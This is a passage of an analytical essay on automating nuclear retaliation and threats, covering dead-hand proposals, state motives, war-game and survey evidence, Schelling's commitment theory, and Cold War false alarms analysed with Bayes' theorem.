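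About five years later, they described the idea in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and, during a real alert, show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would authorise the response itself. The president would switch the system to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that it was on.

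The manual mode addresses a real weakness, which is that American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and so would face the decision for the first time during an actual attack. Going through the scenarios in advance would help, as would a computer that gave the president a few more minutes to decide. But neither requires an automatic mode, and a president could start attending the exercises without any new technology.

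The automatic mode would also lack Perimeter's best feature, which was that it was meant to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The American system would launch on warning without the president, acting on its own assessment of incoming weapons before any had exploded. A false warning could therefore start a war that Perimeter would not have started.

#### Would it retaliate, and would that deter anyone?

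An automated system could retaliate without having to survive an attack on the White House, and it cannot refuse an order or freeze under pressure. The Soviet test of 1984 suggests that the machinery can work. The United States has built something comparable on a small scale. According to Lowther and McGiffin, early B-52 bombers had a device that would detonate their nuclear weapons if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

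A national system would depend on the same sensors and communications as the president, so an attack that cut off the president could also cut off the machine. O'Brien argues that these sensors and communications are extremely vulnerable in a major war, and that an adversary would also try to feed them false data beforehand. To guard against error, Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms of different design to agree before data goes forward, with a person stepping in if they disagree. This is sensible, but algorithms are most likely to disagree when the data are damaged or incomplete. The system might therefore have to hand the decision back to people during the kind of attack it was built for.

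Even an automated system that worked perfectly would deter only an opponent who believed it would retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin argue that deterrence depends on the adversary believing it cannot prevent retaliation, and an automatic response should strengthen that belief. But an opponent cannot see the software, and one that already expects retaliation from submarines has little more to fear from an automated system.

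#### Comparing the two risks

The argument also holds only if the machine prevents more wars than it causes. Suppose that in a given year, without the machine, an opponent would attempt a disarming strike with probability *a*. Suppose also that the machine would deter a fraction *d* of such attempts and would launch wrongly with probability *w*. Either a disarming strike or a wrongful launch would probably mean nuclear war, so the machine reduces the danger only if *a* × *d* is greater than *w*.

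As an example with invented numbers, if *a* is 1 in 1,000 a year and the machine deters half of the attempts, it must launch wrongly less than once in 2,000 years. If the country already has submarines that nobody can find, the machine might deter only one attempt in a hundred, and the limit becomes one wrongful launch in 100,000 years.

Lowther and McGiffin do not estimate any of these quantities. Their best evidence that *w* could be small is that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 without an accidental nuclear explosion, because the weapons had redundant safety features. But those features are designed to stop a weapon from going off, whereas an automatic launch system has to launch weapons whenever its conditions seem to be met, so the accident record is weak evidence that *w* is small.

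#### Other ways to meet the same need

O'Brien lists several cheaper remedies: mobile command posts, redundant communications, and letters of last resort like Britain's. He would also restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay aloft longer while deciding. These measures all make retaliation more certain without making it faster.

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin considered a more robust second-strike force, with missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They accepted that it could deter an attack, but objected that it meant accepting many American deaths in an enemy's first strike, perhaps losing the country's leaders, and radically changing a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. They also considered striking first on intelligence that an attack was imminent, and placing missiles close to Russia or China to frighten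 them into arms control. They wrote that the United States' choice of option was not their primary concern.

For the United States, the replies seem stronger than the proposal. It already has submarines at sea, and better communications with them would help under almost any kind of attack. An automatic launch system would help only if the attack was too fast for the president to respond, visible to the sensors, and able to stop every other part of the arsenal from retaliating. But this argument depends on having submarines, and several nuclear states have few good ones or none.

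### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the more a country fears it could not retaliate without autonomous systems, the more attractive those systems will look, even if they are risky. Horowitz restated the idea in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writing that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. Besides automating launch decisions, a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on drones, or let missiles choose more of their own targets.

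The inequality above shows why this is plausible. A machine deters more attacks, so *d* is larger, when the opponent would otherwise have a good chance of escaping retaliation. Missing an attack is also much worse for a state that cannot recover from it, so that state has reason to tolerate more false alarms. But *w* is probably larger for the same states. A state with a small, vulnerable arsenal is unlikely to have the best satellites or the most thorough testing, so the states most tempted to automate may also have the least reliable systems.

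According to Horowitz, Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may therefore depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, which would help explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons, combined with missile defences, could give the United States a first-strike advantage. ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI* also discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

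The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, many of them on submarines. It mainly feared losing its leaders and their links to the forces. A state can therefore have plenty of weapons and still lack confidence in its ability to retaliate, because that ability also depends on its command system.

Fear can also distort a computer's output. The Soviet leadership had the KGB develop a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American power and was meant to warn when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted what the leaders already believed, and that the program's assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears. VRYAN was only advisory, but an automated launch system could have the same bias in its data or settings.

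Chinese officials have worried that their forces would fail to detect a surprise attack by fast, stealthy weapons. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on Lora Saalman's research, contrast this with American officials' main worry, which is false alarms. They reported in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to avoid missing an attack. This is the clearest match between a state's fear and its choice of technology, though decision support is far from automated launch.

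China also offers a way to test the prediction. It has since begun what the later War on the Rocks article calls an unprecedented expansion of its arsenal. If more of that arsenal can survive an attack, Chinese leaders should become less willing to take risks with automation. If they become more willing instead, something other than fear of losing the ability to retaliate must be driving them.

Horowitz says only that Pakistan might be more tempted than other states to automate nuclear decisions. This is plausible because a missile from India would leave Pakistan's leaders almost no time to respond. But Pakistan could address the same fear without new technology by giving officers launch authority in advance, and its officials deny having done even that.

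North Korea is probably the best fit, since it has a small arsenal and far stronger opponents. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not make clear whether officers or a machine would launch the strike, so it is evidence of a pre-authorised response but not of automation.

American behaviour today fits the prediction well. In 2024, STRATCOM's commander ruled out letting AI make nuclear decisions, according to TechSpot. The Air Force decided to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, who was in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly because of the aircraft's nuclear role.

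Earlier American history fits the prediction less well. Eisenhower approved his instructions in 1959, a year before the first American missile submarine went on patrol, as the prediction would suggest. But the Furtherance orders were still in force in 1968, when such submarines had been at sea for years. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate may better explain why a government adopts such an arrangement than why it keeps one.

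More generally, the prediction is hard to test because nobody can directly measure a government's confidence in its second strike. Inferring fear from an interest in automation, and then using that fear to explain the interest, would be circular. This is less of a problem for China, because the evidence of its fear comes from what its officials have said. For Pakistan there is very little evidence of either kind. Horowitz treats the matter as an empirical question for the years ahead, which seems right.

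Even a frightened government might hold back from delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. A hidden flaw in a launch system is also worse for a weak state than for a strong one, because the weak state would be less likely to survive the resulting war.

### Rulers who distrust their officers

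Some rulers fear their own officers as much as a foreign attack. Horowitz argues that autocrats often choose commanders for loyalty over competence and split their armed forces into rival bodies so that none can seize power alone. Nuclear weapons make the problem worse because officers who secretly oppose the ruler might refuse an order to launch. Automation reduces the number of people in the chain of command who could refuse.

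A ruler who fears disobedience needs automation that carries out his orders without anyone else's consent, which is different from the system Lowther and McGiffin want. He does not necessarily want a machine that decides without him, and he may dislike the idea for the same reason that he dislikes independent generals. Horowitz accepts that autocrats may at first be sceptical of AI because they want to keep control themselves, but expects them to accept it eventually because they distrust their own people.

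A ruler who automated retaliation would still have to trust the people who write the software, maintain the hardware and guard the switch. Plotters would then need to win over a few technicians instead of many officers, which could make the ruler's position less secure.

This motive is hard to tell apart from the fear of losing the second strike, because the same countries tend to have both. Russia, China and North Korea are autocracies, and each has reason to doubt that it could retaliate after an American attack. Democracies with small arsenals, such as Israel and India, would be better test cases. Horowitz notes that Israel, like the United States and Britain, regularly stresses the importance of its trained personnel, but such statements are weak evidence about its nuclear plans.

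### A war game about vulnerable command systems

Since governments keep these plans secret, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study the question. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, and 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise.

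Each team had four to six players and faced two crises. In the milder one, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed it. In the more serious one, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Three of the early sessions included only the milder crisis, so 97 teams played the more serious one.

The organisers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that Other State had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Our State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that they had such a weapon, and the remaining teams were given both conditions or neither. The wording was nearly identical whichever side had the weapon, so any difference in behaviour should come from whether a team was exposed to it or owned it.

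Fear did not drive exposed teams to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, though Schneider and colleagues had expected that it might. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the serious one, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon themselves. Of the teams that had it, 21 per cent of those that were not exposed used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those that were. Among players whose teams were exposed but did not have the cyber weapon, 60 per cent said in the milder crisis that being exposed had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the serious one. Several explained that they doubted whether their weapons would work.

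Exposed teams did turn to delegation, however. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" pre-delegated nuclear use to lower levels of command or even automated it, but the article gives no number. Counting was difficult because the response form, reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, listed sixteen actions to tick, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but not pre-delegation or automation. Teams had to think of these measures themselves and write them in.

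The article quotes four such plans from the 60 teams exposed to the cyber weapon. One would "emphasize dead hand orders" to the nuclear forces, and another would move the command system to "an autonomous level". In the third, from the milder crisis before any invasion, Our State would give lower commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and would tell Other State about it. In the fourth, Our State would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

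Four out of 60 is a minimum count, so it doesn't show how often people under this kind of pressure think of delegation. The quotations do show that intelligent people can come up with it unprompted. The game probably made delegation look better than it is, because it contained no false alarms and teams that automated their weapons never faced the consequences of a mistake. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon much more powerful than a real one is likely to be, unless the target has a highly centralised command system with few backups.

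Most teams that had the cyber weapon, by contrast, used it in the serious crisis: 82 per cent of those with only the weapon and 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable to one. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyber attack less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 combined that with attacks by other means, such as air strikes.

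Each team played alone, so the two reactions never met in the game, but they could in a real crisis. One government, afraid for its command system, might let its commanders retaliate if an enemy disables that system, while the other government sees disabling it as a quiet way to prevent a nuclear launch. If the other government does not know about those orders, or does not believe in them, an attack it meant as a precaution could start a nuclear war.

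## Making a nuclear threat believable by removing human choice

A government can also use automation to win a confrontation it started. Perimeter and the proposed American dead hand were defensive, meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. But a government could invade a neighbour and announce that its computers will launch a nuclear weapon if anyone intervenes, expecting other countries to stay away. Opponents tend to doubt such a threat when a leader would have to carry it out, and they might doubt it less if a machine would.

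### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

If two countries can destroy each other, neither has a good reason to start a nuclear war over a third country, and both know it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that the United States would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that it would fire missiles at Russia to defend France. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the Americans would really trade New York for Paris.

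Whether a nuclear threat is believable depends on what the leader would do if it failed to deter. The opponent would already have done what the threat was meant to prevent, and carrying out the threat would bring retaliation without undoing that act. A sensible leader would therefore reconsider, as any sensible opponent would expect.

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics find little evidence that they do, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Delegating Destruction*. Their standard example is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Others think that a leader can make these threats work by taking steps that raise the risk of war for both sides.

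Leaders have sometimes tried to sound as if they would have no choice. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles at the time that could hit Washington.

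John F. Kennedy did something similar on 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring a "full retaliatory response". Less than six months earlier, his defense secretary had said that American retaliation would be controlled and flexible. Schelling still thought the threat had some credibility, because announcing such a policy must have made a full response somewhat more likely. But both Khrushchev and Kennedy could still have changed their minds.

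### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution, which he first published in 1960, was to threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". As Schelling (1980) explains in *Randomization of Promises and Threats* and the chapter after it, the threat works because the threatener does not fully control what happens next. Suppose two people are in a boat, and one says he will tip it over unless the other rows. The other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even though neither wants it to.

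In a nuclear crisis, a government can put its forces on alert or fight a limited war to raise the risk that a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread intention will lead to full-scale war. Schelling imagined an ideal device for this purpose, a small box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if it lands on a certain number. The owner shows the opponent how the box works and that nobody can stop it until the opponent complies.

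The better-known illustration is the game of chicken. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policies of East and West to this game. Two drivers speed towards each other along the white line of a straight road, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that no one else can prevent the crash. As the New Statesman points out, the game encourages behaviour that makes it more dangerous, and pretending to be drunk can also be rational.

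In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go and can still steer. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have used the system to frighten anyone this way. The other side may also have given up some control already. NATO's members have promised to defend one another, and Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so a British government would find it hard to stay out of a war there. If both sides have made commitments they cannot undo, the result is the crash both wanted to avoid.

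Schelling's box carries a small chance of war each day, while an automated launch system is supposed to fire for certain if the opponent crosses a line and never otherwise. Schelling had a good argument for the smaller threat. A threatener may misjudge what the opponent cares about, the message may not get through, or the opponent may be unable to stop its own forces in time. Any of these failures means war if the threat was certain war, but if the threat was a 1-in-20 chance of war, the odds are still nineteen to one that both countries escape.

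Schelling also saw an advantage in making the mechanism as automatic as possible. An opponent who thinks the threatener might lose their nerve has a reason to hold out, which prolongs the danger. If nobody can stop the machine and the opponent believes this, that reason disappears.

### What the target has to weigh

Let *V* be what the target loses by yielding, and *D* what it would lose if the other side used nuclear weapons. Let *p* be the total chance of nuclear use if the target defies the threat, and *q* the chance of mistaken use if it yields. On average, defying costs *pD* and yielding costs *V* + *qD*. The target does better by yielding when

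(*p* − *q*)*D* > *V*

The target weighs what it would lose by yielding against how much danger yielding would remove, so danger that remains either way gives it no reason to yield.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target would lose 1,000 units from nuclear use and 30 from yielding. The table compares a leader who keeps control of the decision with three machines that are equally dangerous to defy.

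| Who or what decides | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*D* | Target's choice when *V* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2% | 0% | 20 | Defies |
| Machine that never errs when obeyed | 6% | 0% | 60 | Yields |
| Machine that sometimes errs when obeyed | 6% | 2% | 40 | Yields |
| Machine that often errs when obeyed | 6% | 4% | 20 | Defies |

Compared with the leader, the worst machine triples the chance of nuclear use if the target defies the threat. It puts no more pressure on the target to yield, however, because yielding no longer makes the target much safer.

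Errors also harm the owner, even when the threat succeeds. Schelling called this the "risk of inadvertent fulfillment" and compared it to a watchdog that bites people who are not trespassing. Suppose the owner would gain 30 units if the target yielded and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The threat is worth making only if 30(1 − *q*) is greater than 1,000*q*, so *q* must be below about 2.9 per cent. The machine with a 2 per cent error rate meets this limit, but its errors reduce the owner's average gain from 30 units to 9.4. The machine with a 4 per cent error rate would leave its owner worse off on average even if the target yielded.

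In his version, Schelling assumed that *q* rises in proportion to the chance of carrying out the threat, as a fiercer watchdog would be more likely to bite anyone. This seems realistic for nuclear weapons because, as the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* points out, an automatic trigger favours "always" over "never".

The chance of a mistaken launch also grows the longer the machine is on. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each day, it is about 3 per cent over a month and 31 per cent over a year. Schelling's box stops once the opponent complies, but a machine that guards captured territory has to stay on for as long as someone might try to retake it, with no obvious end date.

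### The Estonia experiments

Nobody is known to have used an automated system for nuclear blackmail, so the best evidence comes from surveys. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain that used the same scenario. In it, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, some years after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

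Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

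Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line (roughly *p*), and said whether Britain should help to cross it (roughly the decision to defy or yield). They also judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake if NATO did not cross the line (roughly *q*).

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and of a mistaken launch by over 13 points. When the threat was automated, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on any of these views, perhaps because a nuclear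 threat of either kind had already pushed the answers close to their limits.

Making the nuclear threat explicit had a large effect of its own. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report that all 800 respondents first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, and 54 per cent supported crossing it. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not, and 45 per cent supported crossing the line.

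The second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. Automation again made the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later essay by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), reports a rise of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, apparently the same one. But automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line, although the difference was in the expected direction.

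The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each saw the automated and non-automated threats in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower (roughly ten MPs) when the threat was automated, but the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without it, and the chance of a mistaken launch at 28.2 per cent with automation and 26.3 per cent without it. Neither difference was significant.

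Automation therefore made the public believe the threat more, but it reliably changed how they wanted to respond only when the wording was strongest. Among MPs, automation changed how they wanted to respond to the threat but not how much they believed it.

#### Fitting the answers to the formula

In the first study, *p* rose by 12.3 points and *q* by over 13, so *p* − *q* stayed about the same or fell slightly. If respondents had followed the formula and their views of *V* and *D* had not changed, automation should not have made them more willing to yield. But strong opposition to crossing the line nearly doubled.

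The averages may hide differences between people. The respondents who became strongly opposed may be those for whom *p* rose much more than *q*. The data are public, so someone could check this.

The respondents may also have changed their view of *D*. A person who imagines a computer running the war might expect the fighting to be harder to stop after the first weapon is used, and the survey questions described above would not have measured this.

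A simpler explanation is that people do not subtract *q*. They see a situation that has become more dangerous in every way and want their country to stay out of it, even if staying out does little to reduce the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the country making the threat, because it aims to make the target feel that nuclear war is possible. This works on a frightened public but should not work on a government that asks how much safer yielding would make it.

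The MPs' answers raise the same puzzle. They became less willing to defy Russia under automation, even though their average *p* − *q* fell from 12.2 points to 10.9. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer. They therefore chose the option that avoided the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case He exists. But this reasoning supports yielding only if yielding makes nuclear war much less likely, and these MPs still put the chance of a mistaken launch at more than one in four if NATO held back.

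Their second explanation is that an unprecedented machine would make it easier for MPs to explain to voters why they backed down. This fits the figures better, because having a better excuse would lower *V*, the political damage from yielding, without any change in *p* or *q*. It also suggests that the effect might fade if such threats became familiar.

#### From a survey to a crisis

The percentages are unreliable. Good Authority's *Would Russia use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* warns that numerical estimates of very rare events are hard to interpret. It reports that 74 per cent of international relations scholars surveyed in mid-2024 put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within two years at 20 per cent or less. The Estonian scenario is more extreme, so the MPs' 39 per cent does not contradict that finding. In the Estonia experiments, 42 to 47 per cent of the public supported crossing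 Putin's line, although most respondents thought he would carry out an explicit threat. Some of them may value the defence of Estonia that highly, but it is more likely that many people who write "60 per cent" do not mean it as a probability they would act on.

People's answers about nuclear weapons also depend on how researchers present the options. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and found that several psychological mechanisms increased support for nuclear strikes, including psychic numbing, in which people feel less as the number of victims grows. Scientific American also reports that answers changed greatly depending on how researchers presented a choice between American soldiers' lives and Iranian civilians' lives. Schwartz and Horowitz's two surveys of the public may be another example, since the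 result was weaker after they removed a sentence from each version. But the surveys used different samples, so chance could also explain the difference.

Some evidence suggests that the public's answers are informative about politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which ordinary people and elites nearly always responded in the same direction. They also cite research in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. A government would find it easier to back down if its voters wanted it to.

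The larger problem is that answering a questionnaire is different from governing in a crisis. An MP filling in a survey doesn't have to consult allies, question intelligence or take calls from the Estonian government, and most MPs would not make the decision anyway. A war game with the same scenario would test the claim better, especially if a second team had to decide whether to switch the machine on. Researchers have already combined the two methods to study another question. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, helped develop a war game called SIGNAL and compared its results with those of a survey based on the same kinds of scenario.

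The experiments so far indicate that an automated threat can make some people more inclined to back down, by an amount that Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call "meaningful but modest". The experiments do not establish that such a threat would change what a government did.

### Proving that the machine is on

In the automated version, all respondents learned from British and American intelligence that the system was active. A real opponent would have to work out whether it was, and would have good reason to suspect a bluff. If automation makes threats more effective, a government can try to get the benefit by announcing a system it has not built, or one it has built but not turned on.

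The obvious way to prove that a nuclear response is automated would be to show the opponent the software, but no government is likely to do this, because the opponent could look for weaknesses in it. Schelling had noticed decades earlier that the evidence that proves a commitment may also help the enemy to defeat it. Even complete source code would not show that the same code was running on the real system, or that it was running today. A test launch could show that the machinery works, but the owner could switch the system off as soon as the test was over.

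An opponent would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz mention intercepted communications, human spies and public statements that would embarrass a leader who turned out to be lying. An opponent might also find the claim easier to believe if the government was losing a war, or was an autocracy known to distrust its own officers. A government caught bluffing once would be harder to believe the next time. None of this would verify the claim, but advances in AI have removed one reason to doubt it, since few people would now question whether a state could build such a system.

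Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the opponent does not have to be certain the machine is on, and that a reasonable chance could be enough. The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how large that chance must be. Let *c* be the opponent's estimate of the chance that the machine is on, and suppose that the leader decides when it is off. With a machine that never errs when obeyed, the pressure on the target is 20 + 40*c*, which exceeds the 30 units it loses by yielding once *c* is above one in four. With the machine that errs 2 per cent of the time, the pressure is 20 + 20*c*, and *c* has to be above one in two. A less reliable machine therefore has to be more believable to have the same effect. The experiments did not vary how sure respondents were, so they cannot show where the threshold lies in practice.

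#### Would a leader give up the choice?

Schwartz and Horowitz think that the usual fears of malfunction and lost control would stop most leaders from handing the decision to retaliate to a machine. Khrushchev and Kennedy, for example, each claimed in public that retaliation would be more or less automatic, but neither automated it. Leaders can easily make such claims without acting on them, so an opponent might discount them.

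A leader whose army is collapsing, and who does not expect to survive defeat, might prefer a gamble that could force the other side to stop over doing nothing. According to press reports that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. But an ordinary nuclear threat from a leader this desperate might also be believable, so automating the threat would add less in the cases where a leader is most likely to do it.

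An automated system also responds only to the triggers programmed into it. The system in the experiments would react to missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could in principle send artillery and ground troops without triggering it. A leader could decide at the time that artillery counts too, but a programmer has to choose the triggers beforehand, and each extra one is another way for the system to fire by mistake. The rule in the experiments was already very broad, since strike aircraft could also be deployed for an ordinary exercise.

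#### The hidden override

A leader would do best with a machine that everyone believes is unstoppable but that the leader can secretly stop. An opponent can work this out too, and no inspection could rule out a hidden switch, a disconnected cable, or a technician with orders to intervene. The opponent would therefore still have to guess whether a person would choose nuclear war.

An override also makes the system safer, because someone who notices a false alarm could stop the launch. It therefore lowers both *q* and *p*. The threat is stronger if the override prevents mistaken launches after the target has yielded, but weaker if it lets the leader back out after the target has defied the threat. The owner would want an override that stops only mistaken launches, but the same switch stops intended ones too, and the person in charge of it would have a few minutes to tell them apart.

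## Whether a machine can be relied on with this decision

A government that gives a machine any part of a nuclear decision assumes that the machine can tell an attack from something that merely looks like one, and that it will then do what its makers intended. The government also assumes that someone will notice if the machine is wrong, because an override only helps if someone does. The evidence on these assumptions comes from Cold War false alarms, psychology experiments, and crises that researchers have simulated with language models.

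### Four false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the computers of Oko, the Soviet network of early-warning satellites, reported one American intercontinental missile and then four more. Petrov decided that the warning was false. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles made little sense. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight on high clouds, at a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits.

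The radars' failure to detect any missiles was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. They could not detect anything below the horizon, so they would also have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour of a real attack. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it reported so few missiles, but this relied on his judgment about how Americans would start a war.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have had radar evidence about fourteen minutes before the supposed impact. But a false alarm was especially dangerous in 1983. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in the intelligence services, the military and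 the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year. A secret American review in 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

American systems had similar failures. On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland detected the Moon rising over Norway and indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*).

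On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, and that a technician had loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer. The National Security Archive says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

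New procedures kept training tapes off the main system, but a different fault caused another alarm within seven months. On 3 June 1980 the screens showed 2 missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. The cause was a faulty chip, which cost 46 cents according to the title of Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. After three incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

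In each of the three later cases, people had a different reason for doubt. Petrov thought the attack was too small. In 1979 the data from other sensors did not match the screens, and in June 1980 the numbers on the screens made no sense. Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, because 1,400 missiles is a plausible size for a real first strike. Software can make all three checks, and modern warning systems very likely do. But an engineer has to think of each check beforehand, and catching the next fault may require one that nobody has thought of.

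### How much an alarm proves

How much anyone should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days (about 27 years), and that the chance of an attack on any given day in peacetime is one in a million. Over a million days, there would be about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real attack. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

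The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm, *h* the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, then

chance that an alarm is real = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In a severe crisis, *b* might be one in 1,000. An alarm from the same system would then be real about 91 per cent of the time. The table includes this case and several variations.

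| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 days | 91% |
| Crisis with ten times the false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 days | 50% |
| Peacetime, two sensors with unrelated errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 1 in 100 million days | 99% |
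| Peacetime, two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 1 in 100,000 days | 9% |

The first row helps explain how a radar could indicate an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty when it was detecting the rising Moon. The figure presumably measured how closely the echoes matched those of incoming missiles. It could hardly have included the chance that the Soviet Union would attack that day, which no radar can measure.

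One false alarm in 10,000 days is also a generous assumption. The American system had at least five serious false alarms between October 1960 and June 1980, or about one every 1,400 days. At that rate, and with the same peacetime chance of attack, about one alarm in 700 would be real.

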